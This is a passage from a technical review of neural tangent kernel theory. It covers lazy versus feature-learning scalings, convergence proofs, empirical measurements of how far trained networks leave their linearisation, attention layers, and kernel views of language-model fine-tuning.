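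| μP | (1/√m) Σ vᵢ φ(√m wᵢ · x) | 1/√m and 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m | 1 | 1 |

*Orders of magnitude for a training step that changes the output by about 1. A neuron's input is the number it passes to φ.*

The last two rows describe the same network in different units. The network's initial output goes to zero as the width m grows, and Yang and Hu prove that this must happen in every feature-learning limit. The standard scaling needs a learning rate that shrinks like 1/m because the updates to all m output weights change the output in the same direction, and a larger rate makes the output diverge as m grows.

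In a wide network, one training step changes individual neurons much more in the mean-field scaling than in the tangent-kernel scaling. For example, suppose a ReLU network with zero starting output is trained on a single input of length 1 with a target of 1, and the step size is set so that the linearised network lands exactly on the target. In the tangent-kernel scaling at width 10,000, a neuron whose output weight and response to the input are both 1 ends the step with both at 1.01. About 0.3% of the active neurons switch off, and the network's new output is within a few per cent of 1. In the mean-field scaling, the same neuron's output weight and response both rise to 2, and a quarter of the active neurons switch off. The network's output is then 0.91 instead of 1, because the linear prediction included contributions from neurons that are no longer active.

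μP differs from several earlier mean-field theories of deep networks in how it scales the matrices between hidden layers. Those theories gave the matrices much smaller random entries than usual, and Yang and Hu point out that this leaves the function stuck at its starting value. μP keeps the usual variance of 1/m for these matrices and changes the scaling only in the first and last layers.

The proof of the classification covers only tanh and a smooth version of ReLU, and only the case where the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Yang and Hu note that a large learning rate can push a network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows like the logarithm of the width. A standard network of finite width can also learn features, even though its infinite-width limit does not.

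### Reaching a global minimum without staying close

Outside the lazy regime, the kernel is not nearly constant, so proofs need another way to show that training does not stall at a bad stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. According to *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026), no general theory does this for finite nonlinear networks trained from an arbitrary initialisation.

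The best-developed results concern infinitely wide networks in the mean-field scaling, where the distribution of neurons replaces the list of weights. Petit and colleagues build on a 2018 argument by Chizat and Bach that training can settle only on a distribution that minimises the loss, provided the starting distribution covers the whole space of weights. If it settled on any other distribution, there would be a region of weights where a neuron's output weight grows without limit, because growth there always lowers the loss. Some neurons would lie in that region, so training would not have settled. Petit and colleagues extend the argument from ReLU and bounded activations to common smooth ones such as GELU, and to a single attention layer, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different words.

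The theorem says that if the distribution of neurons converges, it converges to a global minimum. It does not prove that the distribution converges, and it gives no training time or sufficient finite width. Infinitely many neurons can easily cover the whole space, but the number a finite network would need grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes a 2018 proof that an infinitely wide two-layer network does converge when trained with added noise, reaching the unique minimum of a modified objective close to the squared loss.

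In *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study deeper networks under μP at infinite width. They prove that the features move substantially and remain linearly independent, so training reaches a global minimum if it converges, but they do not prove that it converges. In *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026) prove convergence for transformers with infinitely many layers and attention heads, but only when the initial loss is small enough and part of the tangent kernel is positive definite at the start. Their proof is therefore closer to the lazy-training proof than the mean-field setting suggests.

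Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) study finite-width networks in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*. They add constant random noise to gradient descent, along with weight decay that matches the starting distribution. Together, the noise and weight decay keep the weights statistically similar to a fresh random draw, so the tangent kernel stays well conditioned even when the weights have moved far from their initial values. The expected loss falls exponentially to a floor that depends on the noise. The theorem assumes only that the labels are bounded, so it also covers random labels.

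The theorem applies only to very wide networks. Let β be the inverse of the noise level and λ the smallest eigenvalue of the average feature matrix for the first layer. The theorem requires β to be at least n/λ and the width to be at least βn/λ, up to logarithmic factors. With n = 50,000 examples and λ = 1, that is 2.5 billion neurons per layer. For a deep network at the usual output scale, the guaranteed floor drops below order 1 only when β exceeds about n²/λ², which raises the required width in this example to about 10¹⁴. In the experiments, the Jacobian did move away from its starting value.

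Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, covers the widest range of networks, including multi-layer transformers of finite size. Wang proves that gradient descent with ordinary learning rates reaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point from almost every start. Wang also proves that every stationary point outside an exceptional set of volume zero is a global minimum. These two results do not by themselves show that training reaches a global minimum, because training from almost every start could still end inside that set. The inequality linking gradient size to loss also depends on the current weights, whereas the tangent-kernel proofs use one constant throughout training.

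*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) gives an explicit convergence rate for training both layers of a two-layer network without an activation function. Such networks can compute only linear functions.

### Can tangent-kernel models learn features?

AI safety researchers argued online about the frozen features. One commenter, citing Yang and Hu, claimed that tangent-kernel models of neural networks miss something essential, because in these models a neuron that detects cars would have to exist at random initialisation. A sceptic doubted this because kernel models performed about as well as ordinary networks on the tasks people had tried. The sceptic also found it implausible that learned features would matter for transfer to new tasks but not for the original one. The commenter replied that the tasks tried so far were simple.

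Small changes in individual neurons do not rule out large changes in features, because a feature can be a weighted combination of neurons. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look at such combinations, which can change a lot while each neuron changes little. For example, Σ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) changes by an amount comparable to its own size, but it is just the network's output multiplied by √m. The changes lie in a few directions of this kind, tied to the outputs at the training points. In such a direction, the vector of all m responses moves by about 1, while its length is about √m. At width 10,000, the squared shift is about 0.01% of the squared length, so it would make little difference to a new output layer for another task.

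As the sceptic suggested, training a lazy network on one task can give it a better starting point for a second, but only the first task's function carries over. If the second task needs the opposite answers, the network starts with errors twice as large as if its outputs had started at zero, even though both tasks depend on the same properties of the input. A network that had learned those properties would only need to reverse the signs of its output weights.

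In the tangent kernel regime, features stay fixed during training because of the factor of 1/√m in front of the output. Another proposed explanation is that the random features can already approximate any continuous function, so there is nothing left to learn. That cannot be the reason, because mean-field networks start from the same random neurons, with the same ability to approximate any continuous function, and their neurons still move.

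Universality also doesn't account for how much data a method needs. The other participant accepted that fixed features might be inefficient, but thought this went beyond the original objection. The commenter answered that efficiency was the point, because with a fixed number of inputs every universal method eventually learns the target. A fair comparison would let the number of inputs grow with the number of examples, as the lower bounds of order d^k do.

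## Do real networks stay near their initialisation?

Chizat and colleagues claimed that networks that perform well in practice are far from the lazy regime. Later measurements mostly support this claim for networks trained from random weights, which usually leave the lazy regime early in training. Pretrained language models often stay close to it when they learn a small new task.

### What researchers measure

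The relative weight change is the distance between the final and initial weights, divided by the length of the initial weight vector. The theory predicts that it goes to zero in very wide networks, but a small value does not prove that training is lazy. A matrix between two hidden layers of width m has length about √m if its entries have variance 1/m, yet a change of length 1 can alter the next layer's response to one input by as much as the original size of that response. At width 10,000, this is a 1% change in the weights. Measurements on single neurons can also mislead, because small changes in many neurons add up across a layer, as *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out.

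A more direct measure is the change in the tangent kernel. The kernel distance treats two n by n kernel matrices as vectors and takes one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when one kernel is a multiple of the other. Ignoring scale is reasonable because multiplying the kernel by a constant changes how fast a linearised network trains but not the fit it reaches.

Researchers also compare the accuracy of a network and its linearisation on new inputs. A large gap is good evidence against lazy training, provided the linearised network has finished training. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence for it, because two models that are both right 58% of the time can disagree on many inputs.

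### How far the weights move

Several researchers had suggested that wide networks forget old tasks less when they learn new ones because their weights hardly move. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested this in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* by training networks of increasing width on sequences of tasks. In two-layer ReLU networks trained on rotated handwritten digits, the relative weight change approached zero as the width grew, and the networks forgot less.

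WideResNets, which are residual image networks with extra channels, behaved differently. When ten-layer WideResNets were trained fully on each task, their relative weight change stayed large even at widths beyond those used in practice, and extra width did not reduce forgetting. Wide networks forgot less only when trained for just a few epochs (passes through the training data), mainly because they had learned less to begin with.

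Wenger and colleagues also tested whether networks meet two conditions from a convergence proof. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel must be positive, and the Jacobian must change by at most a sixth of its smallest singular value within a certain distance of the initialisation. Fully connected networks met the eigenvalue condition at a width of about 500, and the WideResNet met it even when narrow. No network met the Jacobian condition at any width tested, not even one with a single hidden layer of up to ten million neurons and only 16 training points. In theory, the change in that network's Jacobian shrinks with width m like m^(−1/6), so a tenfold reduction requires a million times as many neurons. For the WideResNet on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the change exceeded the limit by many orders of magnitude, and more images made it worse.

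So these networks are wide enough for their linearisations to fit the targets exactly, but not wide enough for the proof to apply. The Jacobian condition is stricter than training requires, because it must hold out to three times the upper bound on how far the linearised network's weights move. Wenger and colleagues also checked it at random points at that distance, not at points that training visits. The measured weight changes are therefore better evidence than this check that practical networks leave the linear regime.

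### When the kernel changes

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs. After that it kept changing at a slower, steady rate, even when the learning rate stayed constant.

To test whether these changes helped, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, linearised it there, and trained only the linearised version from then on. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of linearising at initialisation. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as 200 epochs of normal training. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) also reports that linearising a trained network works much better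 than linearising at initialisation, by a margin that depends on the architecture.

Fort and colleagues then replaced the linearised phase with ordinary training at a very low learning rate. This did better than linearised training only when they switched in the first few epochs. Small steps alone therefore do not make a network of this size lazy at the start of training.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, dispute the idea that the kernel improves quickly and then slows down. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses, extracted its kernel at various points in training and fitted each kernel to the full training set. For about the first 140 steps, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly changed, and the network behaved like the linear model built from its starting kernel. The kernel then improved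 steadily on logarithmic axes until the network had nearly fitted the training data.

The two sets of measurements are compatible. If each doubling of the training time cuts the error by the same proportion, progress looks fast and then slow on ordinary axes, but steady on logarithmic ones. Both sets of measurements also show that the starting kernel stops describing the network early in training.

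Even if a network's kernel settles late in training, its early training may not have been lazy. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer, an image model built from attention layers, over 800 epochs. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs, and the kernel looked almost constant after about 200. In the lazy regime, it would have been almost constant from the beginning. The measurement used only ten training points.

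### Networks against kernels on images

Researchers can compute the infinite-width kernel of an architecture exactly and fit it to data without training a network. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) did this for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about 6 points below the corresponding finite network.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a broader comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. The fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and the convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. One kind of convolutional network passed every image position separately to the output layer, and the other averaged over positions first (pooling).

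| Network | One network | Average of 64 networks | Linearised network | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.1% | 48.6% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 71.3% | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6% | 85.2% | about 70% | 77.0% |

*Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the unit-variance convention, with small learning rates and no weight decay for the networks, and tuned regularisation for the kernels.*

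The fully connected networks performed worse than their kernel mainly because of their random starting functions. Averaging the outputs of 64 networks cancelled most of this randomness, and the average matched the kernel. For the networks with pooling, averaging widened their lead over the kernel from 4 points to 8, so randomness does not explain that lead.

The 70% for the linearised network with pooling understates how well the linear approximation can do, because the network's kernel is so badly conditioned that training accuracy was still below 90% after more than ten million steps. The infinite-width kernel gives a fairer comparison, because the researchers could solve for its fit directly.

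Better kernels later narrowed the gap. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) reached 89.8% on CIFAR-10 with a kernel built layer by layer from an architecture, without the derivatives that define the tangent kernel. A network with the same architecture reached 93.4%, and 96.0% with more data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The kernel beat the network on small subsets of the data until the researchers added batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling signals inside a network.

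*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) reports 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the kernel also used augmented images. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7%, which is between the published results of 43.1% and 45.4% for two networks trained without augmentation. However, networks normally train with augmentation and gain a lot from it.

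### How the gap grows with data

The accuracy gap at one dataset size depends on that size and on many training choices. Vyas and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error falls as the number of training images n grows. The error followed n^(−β), where a larger β means the model learns more from additional data. They trained the network and both kernels with the same optimiser, and used the unit-variance convention so that all three would agree at infinite width.

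| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model from the starting kernel | 0.185 | × 42 |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | × 26 |
| Network, 64 channels | 0.307 | × 10 |
| Network, 16 channels | 0.276 | × 12 |
| Network, 1,024 channels | 0.279 | × 12 |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate × 3 | 0.333 | × 8 |
| Network, 64 channels, learning rate ÷ 10 | 0.262 | × 14 |

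*Dogs against horses. The last column is calculated from the exponents.*

Changing the width by a factor of 64 did not bring the exponent close to the kernel's. But with the number of images fixed at 4,000, the network's error first fell with width and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. This effect was stronger on a second task with 1,000 images and up to 4,096 channels. Networks therefore do approach the kernel limit as they widen, but on these tasks they lose accuracy as they near it.

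The change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage. Vyas and colleagues fitted the kernel of a fully trained network to the same images, and it did about as well as the network itself. A kernel from a network trained on 64,000 images did well on small datasets, but its learning-curve exponent was only 0.097, so it gained little from more data.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, found tasks on which the linearised network generalises better than the full network. On those tasks, the full network overfits mostly because its kernel changes during training. Which network generalised better, and by how much, depended on the architecture, the task and the amount of data.

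### Why practical networks leave the linear regime

Depth matters because the effects of successive layers multiply. If each of 20 layers changes its response by 1%, the changes can compound to 22%. Some theorems bound the gap between the kernel of a network of width m and its infinite-width limit by about 1/√m, times a constant that depends on the depth L. Wenger and colleagues point out that the required width grows like L⁶ in one such theorem and exponentially in L in another, so networks would have to be orders of magnitude wider than they are deep. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, whereas 96⁶ is about 8 × 10¹¹. According to the proofs, these widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may be enough. Still, Wenger and colleagues found that even a three-layer network of width 128 made very different predictions from its infinite-width limit, and that widening it tenfold did not help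 much.

Methods designed for the kernel regime can fail for the same reason. Wenger and colleagues tested an algorithm that chooses actions by adding an uncertainty bonus to each predicted reward. The bonus derived from kernel theory was so large that the algorithm mostly explored and often did no better than choosing at random. Widening the network tenfold made no visible difference.

Large learning rates make the linear approximation fail at any width. A linearised network diverges when the learning rate exceeds 2/Λ, where Λ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue, but a real network can still converge by moving to weights where the kernel is smaller. For example, a model with two parameters a and b, output ab and target 0 has kernel a² + b². Suppose the kernel starts at 2.5, the output starts at 0.1 and the learning rate is 1. The linearised model multiplies its error by −1.5 at every step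 and diverges. In the real model, the size of the error grows to 0.42 over five steps, but each step also shrinks the kernel. Once the kernel falls below 2, the error shrinks towards zero, and the kernel ends at about 1.26, half its starting value.

In the 2020 experiments by Lee and colleagues, learning rates above this threshold improved the fully connected networks and those with pooling by 1 to 2 points. Marreddy and Liu's fixed-kernel formula closely follows the loss of a small network, but they say it does not cover learning rates this large.

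Weight decay also pulls the weights away from their starting values. In the same experiments by Lee and colleagues, weight decay improved every architecture by 1 to 2 points. Combined with early stopping, it improved the convolutional networks without pooling by 10 to 15 points, and they then outperformed their kernel.

Long training has a similar effect, especially with cross-entropy loss, which keeps the weights moving indefinitely. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) derives error bounds for transformers that stay close to their initialisation. Those bounds no longer apply if training runs long enough for the total weight change to reach order 1, or if the network uses a scaling such as μP that makes the features move.

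The amount of data also matters. Vyas and colleagues note that almost all practical networks have enough parameters to fit their data but far fewer neurons per layer than examples, whereas the theory assumes far more neurons per layer than examples.

### Attention

An attention layer combines its inputs, giving more weight to those that are similar. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) studied a simplified version in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*. It replaces each training image with a sum of all the training images, weighted by their inner products with that image. If the rows of X are the images, the layer's output is XXᵀX. A ReLU network with one hidden layer then takes this output as its input.

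Let G = XXᵀ be the matrix of inner products between the images. After the attention layer, the matrix is G³, so each eigenvalue is cubed, and so is the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one. The layer strengthens whatever most images have in common. This makes the images more alike, and similar inputs are harder to fit with the tangent kernel.

Minoza and colleagues derive a width of order κ⁶ n log n for the network's kernel to be close to its infinite-width limit. They measured κ at about 1,200 for the MNIST handwritten digits and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, which gives widths of about 10²⁴ and 10²⁹ neurons.

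They also trained networks of up to 4,096 neurons and measured how far their predictions were from those of the infinite-width kernel.

| Data and model | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, without attention | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, without attention | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

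*Distance between the trained network's predictions and those of its infinite-width kernel.*

As width increases, the distance from the kernel limit falls for the ordinary network and grows for the network with attention, although on MNIST the latter does not grow at every step between these widths. Minoza and colleagues predicted this trend. But on CIFAR-10 the network with attention is closer to its kernel limit than the ordinary network at every width in the table, so the distances do not show that attention is further from the kernel regime.

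Their theorem is also weaker than the title of their paper. The proof uses an upper bound on how much a random kernel deviates from its average, so it shows that about κ⁶ n log n neurons are enough, but not that fewer would fail. The bound also applies only at initialisation, so it does not describe training.

The experimental set-up also limits the conclusions. The attention layer has no trainable parameters, so it only changes the inputs to an ordinary network. The hidden weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical neuron's input is about 0.01 for images of length 1. At width m = 4,096, a shift of 1/√m is about 0.016, enough to switch many neurons on or off. Both kinds of network are therefore less lazy than they would be with the usual starting weights.

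Real transformers use softmax to turn the similarities into attention weights. Minoza and colleagues found that with softmax the distance from the kernel limit was almost zero, but only because all the images had become practically identical after the attention layer, so the kernel could no longer distinguish them. They extended their width bound to attention with trainable projections at initialisation, but did not test a transformer of practical size.

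They connect their result to methods that estimate which training examples influenced a prediction, many of which assume that the model is near the kernel regime. They slightly altered the most influential images and counted how often an image's estimated influence changed sign. With ten classes, the sign changed for 28.9% of the images on MNIST with attention and 3.3% without. On CIFAR-10 the rates were 19.1% and 3.1%, but attention made no clear difference when the task was to tell cars from planes. They computed these estimates from the kernel formula, so the sign changes show that the kernel is sensitive to its inputs, not that training departed from the linear regime.

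### The optimiser explanation

Fixed features may not be the only reason kernels do worse than networks. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (Sernau, 2024) argues that the usual kernels imitate plain stochastic gradient descent, while the best networks are trained with optimisers such as Adam, which uses momentum and adapts the step size of each weight.

Sernau first argues that an infinitely wide network does not need to move its hidden weights, because it already contains neurons with every possible set of them. If training would have made neurons pointing in a certain direction twice as common, doubling the output weights of the neurons that already point that way has the same effect. A finite network may have no neurons pointing in a needed direction, so the argument does not show how much width or data a practical network needs.

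Sernau trained versions of a six-layer transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, with its feed-forward blocks (the parts between the attention layers) replaced by one of several alternatives. A standard kernel version did worse than an ordinary block whose first weight matrix was frozen at random values. Neither block can learn features, so frozen features cannot explain the difference. A kernel version that follows a modified form of Adam closely tracked the frozen block across a wide range of widths.

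This is good evidence that the optimiser explains part of the gap in transformers. It does not show that kernels match fully trained networks. Sernau predicts that the two converge at infinite width but leaves the test to future work. The optimiser also does not explain the image results of Vyas and colleagues, whose network beat both kernels when all three used the same optimiser.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

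Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained model on a new, usually smaller dataset. The tangent kernel is defined at any weights, so researchers can also compute it at the pretrained weights and ask whether fine-tuning stays close to them. In the linear approximation, the distance from the starting weights to the nearest fit is proportional to the starting error, so a model that is already nearly right needs only a small change in its weights.

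Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) turned this into a theorem in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. If a pretrained model's error on the new task goes to zero as the model gets wider, fine-tuning becomes linear and the kernel stays fixed. They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with over 100 million parameters that predicts missing words, using 14 text classification tasks and 16 or 64 examples per class. They phrased each task as filling in a missing word, such as completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible" for a film review.

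The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 16 examples per class, it scored 88.3% on film reviews, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. It scored only 56.0% on classifying questions by type, against 80.3% for fine-tuning, perhaps because the prompt for that task was just a colon. On tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by only 3 points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 without one.

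Fine-tuning may work differently from the kernel even on a task the kernel solves, so Malladi and colleagues also checked the fine-tuned models directly. Eight tasks consistently passed, but the criteria were lenient. The linearised model had to achieve only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by an average relative distance of up to 2. "Nearly linear" describes fine-tuning well on some of these tasks, but only roughly on others.

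The kernel view also suggests why LoRA works. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix W fixed and adds a product BA of two much smaller matrices. B starts at random values and A at zero, so the initial gradient with respect to A is a random projection of the gradient with respect to W. Random projections roughly preserve inner products, and the kernel consists of inner products of gradients. If B and A are large enough, LoRA therefore has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and trains in nearly the same way whenever fine-tuning is linear.

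*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends the theory to pretrained transformer decoders, the type of model behind most chatbots, by proving that their kernel stays stable during training if the model is wide enough. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) describes another recent approach, which adds a penalty on the weights to keep the linearisation accurate and uses the eigenvalues of the resulting kernel to choose which layers to train.

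Most of this evidence comes from small classification tasks, and Malladi and colleagues used a single pretrained model in their experiments. They also show that training can leave the linear regime even when a nearby solution exists. On a news topic classification task, the kernel consistently did well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not linear. They attribute this to the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was too large for the linear approximation to hold.
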